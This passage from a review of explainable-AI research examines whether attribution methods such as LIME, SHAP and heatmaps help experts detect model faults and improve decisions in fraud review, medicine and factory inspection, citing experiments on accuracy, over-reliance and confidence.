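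In the third round, all the questions made clinical sense and all the weights had the expected signs, but the model performed poorly at one site. The team discovered this only by testing the sites separately. The other site contributed three times as many children, and loss of consciousness, the strongest predictor there, was much less informative at the smaller site.

*More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), a later reflection on the project, says the team spent only one to two hours on each round. The project shows what a clinician and data scientists can find together, but not what the clinician could have found alone. It also had no comparison team working without the weights. The sign requirement carries a similar risk to editing curves. A language model supplied the expected signs, so the procedure could reject a true relationship that contradicts common medical belief.

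### Wolves, huskies and hospital tags

Asthma and "brain bleed" were easy to question because they appeared by name in a model's list of terms, but a photograph has no such list. LIME's developers tested whether highlighted patches could help people find a fault in an image classifier. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

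The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one machine learning course. They first answered questions about ten predictions shown without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same images with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
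|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group that took a second look without explanations, so some of the change could come from extra thinking time. But the number who identified snow more than doubled, and LIME probably caused much of the increase.

LIME's developers also tested people without machine learning expertise, using a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier relied partly on authors' names and other header information. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts but only 57% accurate on websites about the same subjects. People recruited online looked at LIME explanations and marked words that the classifier should ignore. The developers retrained it without those words and repeated the process with new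 participants. The classifier's average accuracy on the websites improved, although each person spent less than four minutes per round. Participants needed only ordinary knowledge of religion because the explanations showed the faults as readable words.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal that a model relies on a spurious signal when reviewers don't know which signal to look for. A spurious signal is one that predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection with it. They trained neural networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images changed its prediction to that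 class for more than 85% of them.

One study tested whether explanations could reveal that a neural network wrongly relied on a tag or blur in its images. It covered four gradient-based attribution methods, but not LIME or SHAP, along with a method that scores concepts named by the user and one that finds the most influential training images. When an image contained a tag, the attribution maps of a faulty network usually highlighted it, so someone who suspected the tag could check. None of the maps reliably revealed the blur. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for networks that did not rely on it, which could lead a reviewer to reject a good model.

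The researchers then compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on images without the signal, and concluded that the maps would not alert a reviewer to the fault. Their measurements only partly support this. For the hand X-rays with tags, three of the four methods had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. So the maps did differ, but a reviewer with only one network has no sound copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown spurious signals.

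Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and gave the other no warning. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
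|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the faulty model lower than people who saw only predictions, but their median rating was neutral. Only people given both a warning and concept scores tended to reject it. Because the user has to name the concepts to test, concept scores can only confirm a suspicion the user already has.

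Several differences may explain why LIME's developers got a better result. They asked participants directly how the classifier told the animals apart, and almost half had thought of snow before seeing any explanation. Both of the classifier's mistakes also suggested that it relied on snow, which is large and easy to name. In the later experiment, participants had to judge whether a model was ready for use, and in half of the design they got no hint of a fault. LIME also highlights whole patches, while the attribution maps mark individual pixels. Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

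Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners to use attributions to test a specific suspicion. For example, to check whether a model relies on a hospital tag, a reviewer needs images that contain the tag and attributions for the class it might indicate. Faults are easier to find in a glassbox model of tabular data. In the pneumonia model, asthma has its own chart whether or not anyone suspects it. But the charts cover only features in the data. Intensive care was not among the model's 46 features, so the doctors had to supply that part of the explanation themselves.

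### Expert ratings and automatic recommendations

Experts' opinions of explanations are easier to collect than evidence that experts can use them to find a model's faults. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning*, Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026) trained a classifier to flag architecture technical debt (shortcuts in a program's structure that make later changes harder) in software issue reports. Ten researchers with at least five years' experience in this or a related area rated the classifier's LIME and SHAP explanations on eight qualities.

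LIME scored higher than SHAP on seven of the eight criteria. The gap was largest for accessibility, where LIME averaged 4.0 out of 5 and SHAP 2.4. SHAP scored higher only for informativeness, by 3.5 to 3.3. Five experts preferred LIME, four preferred SHAP and one found them equally effective. LIME's highest score, 4.1, was for causality, meaning how much an explanation might help to identify causal relationships. That is a little worrying, because LIME's word weights describe only the classifier.

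The experts had no planted faults to find, but the explanations contained possible clues to real ones. They highlighted some words that had little to do with technical debt, including "from", "class" and "camel", which is part of a software project's name. Sutoyo and colleagues treat such words as a limitation of the explanation methods and suggest filtering them out. However, the classifier may have learned to associate that project with technical debt, and a filter would then hide the fault. A reviewer could check this by deleting "camel" from some reports and running the classifier again.

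*Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) used a program to turn SHAP values into recommended changes to a clinical model. The clinical model was a Cox regression, a standard medical model that uses a weighted sum of features to estimate how soon an event is likely to happen. The study used the records of 220,341 people in Scotland aged 50 or over, 3.85% of whom had a fall or related injury within a year. The researchers also trained a more flexible model made of many decision trees and explained it with SHAP.

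An earlier version of the study, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, describes how the program makes recommendations. The program suggests dropping a feature whose average attribution is negligible. If a feature's values and attributions are almost uncorrelated, it suggests replacing the straight line in the Cox model with a curve. If attributions differ significantly between two groups, such as people under and over 65, it suggests adding an interaction.

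In the published version, the program cut the number of features from 59 to 44 and added curves for four features and four interactions with age. The C-index rose from 0.715 to 0.719. This index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who falls sooner. The gain is four more correct pairs per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from one to seven. Starting from all 409 available features, the program raised the C-index from 0.713 to 0.722 and cut the number of parameters from 423 to 129. The shorter list is probably more useful than the extra accuracy to a clinician who has to review the model.

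The study gives less reason to rely on checking the recommendations for medical plausibility. In the earlier version, the program recommended 221 interactions, and Yan and colleagues reported that existing literature supported all of them. The published model has four interactions. The two versions used different groups of patients and follow-up periods, so the other interactions aren't necessarily wrong. But if all 221 passed the check, it may not be strict enough to catch a false one.

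The earlier program also recommended dropping visual impairment, probably because it was rare or added little to the predictions. The researchers cite this as a recommendation that people should evaluate critically. A clinician might keep the feature because poor eyesight matters greatly to the few patients who have it, even if it hardly affects predictions on average.

### How to review a model

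These cases suggest a procedure for a domain expert working with someone who can run the model:

1. Before looking at any chart, the expert writes down which way each important feature should affect the prediction, when staff record it and what people will do with the prediction. This makes it harder to invent a story that fits the chart.
2. The expert reads the curves of the important features and marks anything that contradicts these expectations or seems too strong. For a black box, the charts should show each feature's attributions across many people, not just one.
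3. For each marked pattern, the two reviewers go back to the records. They check how many people it depends on, how staff coded missing values and whether those people received different treatment.
4. The data scientist changes the suspicious feature, runs the model again, and measures accuracy separately for each site and group.
5. If the data are wrong, the reviewers correct them and retrain the model. If the data are right but the pattern would cause harm in use, they can edit the curve. They record their reasons and then review the model again, because retraining may move the pattern to a correlated feature.

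None of the medical teams compared this kind of review with a careful study of the data alone, so nobody knows how much the explanations add. They are more useful for finding some faults than others.

| Fault | Example | Can an expert see it in an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| A feature counts in a harmful direction | Asthma lowers the risk of death | Yes, if the feature has its own curve or weight |
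| The model uses information from after the decision | "Brain bleed" | Often, if the expert knows when staff record it |
| A number stands for a missing or normal value | Heart rate of zero | Often, if the curve has an odd shape |
| A visible signal isn't a named feature | Hospital tag on an X-ray | Sometimes, if the expert already suspects it |
| A signal is hard to see | Blurred background | Not reliably, even if the expert suspects it |
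| The model performs poorly at one site | Head injuries at the smaller site | No, this requires a separate test |

Experts also have trouble finding a harmful pattern that matches their expectations. Suppose intensive care had removed only part of the extra danger from asthma, instead of reversing it. The chart would have shown asthma raising the risk slightly, as doctors expected, and probably nobody would have questioned it. The model would still have underestimated the danger of sending asthma patients home. To catch this, reviewers would have to ask how each important feature had affected patients' treatment, even when its curve looks right.

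## Do explanations improve the decisions of analysts and clinicians?

The team that reviewed the head-injury model spent one to two hours on each round and could retrain the model afterwards. A fraud analyst or hospital doctor who receives a model's advice on a single case often has only minutes, and can only follow the advice or overrule it. Organisations add attributions to the advice hoping that the expert will notice when the model is wrong. In most experiments with professionals, showing an explanation with the prediction improved accuracy little more than showing the prediction alone, although it often made people more confident. A few experiments found real gains in accuracy, most clearly among factory inspectors.

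### What a fair test needs

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) sets out four requirements for these experiments. Participants should perform the real task, and the measure of success should reflect what the organisation wants. The data should come from the place where the tool will be used. The participants should be people who do the job. The design should separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the model, with enough cases to detect a difference.

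Many studies replace the real decision with an easier task, such as asking people to guess the model's output from its explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which success at guessing the output did not predict success at the real decision.

Even tests with real experts can lack the right comparison. In 2018, Scott Lundberg and colleagues asked five anaesthetists to judge the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, with and without a model's predictions explained by SHAP. They did better with the explained predictions. But none of them saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may account for all of the improvement.

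Researchers can randomly assign people or cases to the prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation. They can also reveal the information in stages, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does, to see how each stage changes the same decision. Staged designs need fewer people, but each stage gives participants more time to think.

Accuracy, time and confidence need separate measures, because an explanation can improve one and worsen another. Acceptance of the advice is different again. When a decision has two options,

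accuracy = a·F + (1 − a)·V,

where a is the share of cases in which the model is right, F is how often the person follows correct advice, and V is how often the person overrules wrong advice. Take a model that is right in 80% of cases and a doctor who follows 90% of its correct advice and overrules half of its wrong advice. The doctor is right in 0.72 + 0.10 = 82% of cases. If a persuasive explanation leads the doctor to accept everything, accuracy falls to 80%. A researcher who measured only acceptance would call that a success.

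### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

The first two fraud experiments used a large online retailer's own model, a type of random forest. The retailer's system automatically approves purchases with low risk scores and rejects those with high ones. Analysts review the purchases in between.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave three professional analysts purchases from this middle band, half of them fraudulent. The analysts worked first from the purchase details alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with the score and the six largest attributions from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models. Accuracy was 62% with the details alone, 51% with the score, and 57% to 60% with the explanations. Decisions took an average of 60 seconds with the details alone, 45 with the score, and 43 to 50 with the explanations.

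Analysts' accuracy fell from 62% to 51% when they saw the score, a drop that was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.08). Adding explanations appeared to recover most of that loss, but none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant. The artificial share of fraud may also have distorted the results, because analysts who expect most purchases to be genuine will approve too many when half are fraudulent. With the score, these analysts caught only a quarter of the frauds.

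Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and purchases they had not seen. This time 15% were fraudulent, the real rate in the middle band. The analysts could also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work. In two placebo conditions, they saw attributions for randomly chosen features or for irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the purchase's timestamp. Each condition had 500 purchases.

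The researchers judged decisions mainly by lost revenue instead of accuracy. They estimated that a missed fraud costs three times the purchase price, because it brings fees and attracts more fraud. They put the loss from blocking a genuine customer at 0.8 times the price, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future purchases worth three times as much. The measure divides the total of these losses by what perfect decisions would have earned.

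| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per purchase | Escalated | "Sure" of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 | 5.9% | 12% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 | 2.2% | 24% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 | 3.2% | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 | 2.8% | 33% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 | 2.6% | 36% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 | 1.2% | similar to score alone |
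| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 | 1.6% | similar to score alone |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The explanations made them slower again without significantly changing accuracy or lost revenue. The placebos performed about as well as the real explanations.

Accuracy is a poor measure of decision quality here. Someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than in any condition in the table, but would lose about 13% of the revenue if fraudulent and genuine purchases had the same average price. The LIME condition had the highest accuracy and the highest losses, though chance could explain both.

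The times include ten minutes for each escalated purchase. Subtracting that allowance leaves about 44 seconds per purchase with the details alone, 38 with the score, 42 to 49 with real explanations and 49 to 53 with the placebos. So the score saved time mainly by reducing escalations. By this measure, the analysts spent as long on purchases with random features as on those with SHAP. That doesn't support Amarasinghe and colleagues' suggestion that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebos, which came last.

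The experiment can't rule out that explanations made the analysts worse at catching fraud. They caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations. With about 75 frauds in each condition, a gap that size could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real. All three analysts went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected results in the later stages.

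LIME and TreeInterpreter significantly increased the share of decisions that analysts were sure about, while the placebos did not. The analysts could therefore tell a sensible list of features from a senseless one. But they made no better decisions with the sensible lists, and they escalated about as many purchases as before.

### Eight Shapley variants in 3,735 reviews

These experiments tested one version of SHAP, and another version might have worked better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore compared eight versions, which differ in how they fill in the features treated as absent. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, which covered risks in pregnancy, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud. Half of the models were logistic regressions and half boosted trees.

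Every participant saw cases with and without explanations, in a randomised design that didn't reveal which version was on the screen. The screen always showed the model's score and the person's data. The explanations added a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

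The statistical analysis allowed for the difficulty of each case and the experience of each reviewer. The results for accuracy, clarity and confidence are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the baseline. The baseline is no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and the average explanation for clarity. Time is given as a multiple of the typical time without an explanation.

| Source of the missing values | Accuracy | Time | Clarity | Confidence |
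|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | 1.04 | 1.16 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The average of every feature | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Evenly spread random values | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Past cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| A different past case for each feature | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Similar past cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Changed cases with a different prediction (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
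| Past cases with chosen model scores | 0.79 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version of the explanations reliably changed reviewers' accuracy. The conditional, counterfactual and average-value versions raised their confidence most. The odds ratio for conditional Shapley values was 1.58, so if reviewers felt strongly confident about 30% of their decisions without an explanation, they would feel that way about 40% with conditional Shapley values.

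The study's estimate of the effect on accuracy is too imprecise to rule out a useful improvement, though it does rule out a dramatic one. For the conditional version, the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 0.68 to 1.44. If reviewers were right 75% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be anywhere from 67% to 81%.

Most participants also weren't experts in what they were judging. On four of the five datasets, at most about 13% said they knew the field, and on the fifth 38% did. The five professional analysts were no more accurate than the others after adjustment for other differences, but that is too few people to show how experts in general respond.

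Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that higher confidence without higher accuracy creates a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Their results make this plausible but don't demonstrate it, because reviewers who were too hesitant before could become more confident without becoming overconfident. To show over-reliance, the study would need evidence that explanations led people to accept more of the model's wrong scores, and the main results don't separate wrong scores from right ones. Reviewers were much less likely to decide correctly when the model's error was large, but this could happen either because they followed the model or because some cases were hard for both them and the model.

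### Do quality metrics predict what people gain?

Developers often choose an explanation method by computing quality metrics, without asking any users. One metric deletes features in order of their attributions and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Another adds the features back in the same order. Others measure how concentrated the attributions are on a few features, how much they shift when the case changes slightly, and how much they differ between cases on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

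Oliveira e Silva and colleagues computed these metrics for the explanations in their study and compared them with the reviewers' ratings. No metric was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Concentrated explanations, which designers often assume are easier to read, were associated with lower confidence.

The individual versions show the same mismatch between metric scores and reviewers' judgments. The version that filled in zeros scored best on the deletion test, but reviewers found its explanations the most confusing. They also found the version based on past cases with chosen model scores confusing, though it scored best on adding features back, concentration and contrast between cases. The version they found clearest did not score best on any of the five metrics.

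This is a good reason not to substitute such metrics for user tests. The metrics still have some value, since a deletion test checks whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and a faithful explanation of a strange model may well be confusing. The metrics also covered all the attributions, while reviewers saw only the top four. Because no version clearly improved accuracy, the study couldn't establish whether any metric predicts better decisions.

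### Clinicians with a biased model

The fraud analysts in these studies mostly received ordinary advice, but *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model is systematically wrong. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

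Participants diagnosed two patients without help, then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw image explanations of the predictions.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
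| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The figures are changes from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. The biased model lowered accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. Explanations reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may have improved some decisions, but accuracy stayed well below the unaided level.

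According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as signs of low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who asked why bone density should matter for pneumonia would have had grounds to reject the prediction. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether participants didn't notice the highlight, didn't understand it or didn't think it was important.

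*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulated cases with safe and unsafe AI recommendations. The physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong. But they paid no more attention to any of the four types of explanation when the recommendation was unsafe. The explanations they rated most useful also weren't the ones they looked at most.

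*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the medical literature, reports that wrong AI recommendations substantially reduced clinicians' performance and that clinicians often couldn't tell them from correct ones. In the studies it covers, explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but they sometimes led people to accept wrong advice.

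### Where explanations helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that explanations help. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 photographs of electronic products for defects. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the model's score, and a random half also saw a heatmap, an image attribution that marks the areas that most affected the score.

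| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty cases and the accuracy on sound cases. The factory workers followed more of the good advice and overruled more of the bad advice. They took no longer, at about five seconds per image.

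In the factory, the model alone scored 95.6%, and workers who saw only the score it gave made the results worse by overriding it. Nearly three quarters of the workers who saw heatmaps beat the model. Their own judgement deserves some of the credit, because they could beat the model only by sometimes disagreeing with it.

The radiologists improved in a different way, following more of the correct advice but overruling less of the wrong advice. Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for the seven-point fall in overruling, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the formula for accuracy implies that, with a model that is right in 80% of cases, following more good advice adds 7.8 points to the radiologists' accuracy and overruling less bad advice subtracts 1.4. Heatmaps would lower their accuracy only if the model were right in fewer than about 42% of cases. A model that is accurate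 overall can be that inaccurate for a particular group of patients, and a heatmap that encourages agreement would then harm decisions about them.

Results from dermatology are less consistent. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the model's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that predictions alone raised accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy further.

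Some positive results come from tests that couldn't have detected harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it more often improves their accuracy, including an explanation that would mislead them if the advice were wrong.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. In comparisons covering 4,589 participants, people given predictions with explanations did better than people with no help. Adding explanations to predictions improved performance only slightly, in comparisons covering 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (attributions,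 counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference.

Carefully designed studies are also scarce in medical imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated eight studies, 16% of its sample, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but the second increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

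### Why experts gain so little

One possible reason is that explanations don't reveal the model's errors. This fits the results for the clinicians who saw the biased model, but not for the Siemens workers, who overruled nearly all of the wrong predictions when they had heatmaps. The difference may lie in what a person can verify. A heatmap on a photograph of a circuit board directs the worker to one component. The workers also had a picture of a faultless product for comparison, so looking at the marked spot could be enough to tell whether the prediction was right.

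An attribution for an online purchase might lead the analyst to the age of the customer's account. The analyst can confirm that the account is two days old, but honest customers open new accounts too. The fraud experiments also used purchases the model was unsure about, and an explanation of an uncertain score may contain nothing to resolve the doubt. Image explanations have the same limitation when the highlighted area doesn't contain the answer. In the biased chest X-rays, a highlighted bone was evidence against the model, but the clinician still had to work out the diagnosis.

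Checking an explanation may also take too much effort. The fraud analysts spent a few more seconds per purchase when they saw one. But they spent at least as long when the features were random, so much of the extra time may have gone into reading the list rather than using it to check the score. In later interviews, one analyst described carefully double-checking the explanations, while another had stopped using them whenever they made no sense. Three analysts are too few to show whether the careful one benefited.

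One analyst suggested putting all the important details on one screen to save scrolling. That would be a good test of this account, because it reduces the effort of checking without changing the explanation. If accuracy stayed the same, effort probably wasn't the main obstacle.

Experts may also gain little because they already know what the chart shows. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the fraud model relies on the same signals as the analysts. Their results support this, since even showing analysts the score barely changed the revenue lost, and a breakdown of the score is unlikely to be more informative than the score itself. In the 2021 experiment, LIME also showed the same feature in 90% of its explanations, and an analyst learns little from seeing it repeatedly.

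If existing knowledge is the reason, people with less of it should gain more. In line with this, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that physicians who weren't specialists in the task benefited considerably from correct advice with explanations. However, existing knowledge can't explain why clinicians followed the biased model and became less accurate, since they surely knew that bone density doesn't cause pneumonia.

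These accounts therefore seem to apply to different cases. Experts may already know the reasons for good advice, but when the advice is bad, the explanation may not contain enough to show whether it is right, or they may not look at the data it highlights. An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by giving specialists and non-specialists the same right and wrong advice, with and without explanations, and tracking whether they look at the highlighted data before deciding.

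### What clinicians want from tools in use

Interviews can reveal problems that a short experiment misses, particularly with tools that hospitals already use. But they can't show what would improve decisions. The fraud analysts, for example, rated their information more highly when they had explanations but didn't make better decisions.

Singapore General Hospital has used a model called CARES-ML since 2023 to predict which surgical patients will die within 30 days or need more than a day in intensive care. Linh Thai (2026) interviewed 27 nurses and doctors who had used it. They found it promising for ambiguous cases but thought its general risk ratings added little to their own judgment in routine ones. They also didn't know what a given rating required them to do, so many treated the tool as a matter of procedure. They trusted it less because they couldn't see its inputs and had little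 evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. An attribution chart could help them see the inputs but wouldn't address their other complaints.

Mingels (2026) found a similar gap between users and developers in a new analysis of interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a result within their normal work. The AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures.

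In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians compared SHAP charts, counterfactual explanations and anchors, which are rules listing feature values that are enough to keep a prediction the same. Most considered SHAP excellent for a quick overview and often sufficient. Eight recommended combining methods, typically adding counterfactuals when a prediction seemed doubtful. One proposed showing the SHAP chart by default and letting the doctor click to see the other explanations. This would save time in routine cases, but doctors would have to recognise doubtful predictions, which clinicians in the experiments often failed to do.

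Clinicians also need support after they disagree with a tool. The clinicians in Mingels's analysis largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported little legal or organisational help with uncertain or mistaken advice.

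## What makes an explanation usable without training in machine learning?

Attribution charts did little to improve the decisions of most fraud analysts and clinicians, but another way of presenting the same information might work better. Researchers have tried simpler models, written summaries, conversations, similar cases and software that requires no coding. They ran many of these tests on lay people, whom they can recruit online by the hundred. Like domain experts, lay people know little about machine learning, but they also lack the experts' knowledge of the field, so an explanation that fails with them could still help an expert.

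### Fewer features and visible workings

A simpler model whose workings anyone can see is an obvious remedy for a confusing explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The only differences were whether the model used two features or eight and whether participants could see its weights. The two-feature model added $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom.

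In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. For ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's price than by adjusting it.

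Participants also saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it by adding $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see that weight corrected the price less than those who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices, closer to the US median, gave the same result. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

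Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. The researchers then measured the weight of advice,

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1,000,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,200,000 has a weight of 0.5. The simple, visible model got no more weight than the complex black box. This time, however, seeing the weights didn't make people worse at correcting the overpriced apartments.

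In the fourth experiment, half of the participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights corrected the price less than people who did not, as before. With the warning, the difference was no longer significant, although the result for one of the two unusual apartments (p = 0.10) does not rule out a smaller effect.

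The warning pointed directly to the problem, so the experiment doesn't show that people can learn to spot such a problem from the weights. But a program can produce similar warnings by flagging cases unlike the model's training data, even if it can't determine whether the prediction is wrong. The weights did help the researchers, who designed the unusual apartments after noticing how much the model added to its price estimate for a bathroom. Seeing how a model works may therefore be more useful to someone searching it for faults than to someone working through a queue of cases.

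### Explanations that are cheap to check

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but in those studies the model alone was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have helped. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test.

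Participants with assistance saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, some groups' explanations were words highlighted by LIME. Accuracy on the beer reviews was 82% for people working alone and 84% for the model. It was 89% for people who saw only the recommendation and confidence, and 88% for those who also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

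Although the totals were similar, explaining the recommended answer on the beer reviews and the law school questions made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations helped when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could recognise its mistakes unaided. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed less often with doubtful recommendations, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

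For the law school questions, a researcher wrote an argument supporting each answer option, so even a wrong recommendation came with a plausible defence. Because these explanations were not attributions, this part of the experiment is better evidence about persuasive text than about feature-based explanations.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's advice.

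They tested this with 731 people and a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted.

| What participants saw or earned | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
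| Path drawn on a small or medium maze | No clear difference from the recommendation alone |
| Path drawn on a large maze | Lower than with the recommendation alone |
| Path written out as "left, up, right" | No clear difference from the recommendation alone |
| Path drawn in blue after it crossed a wall | Zero, among 15 people |
| 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent | Lower |

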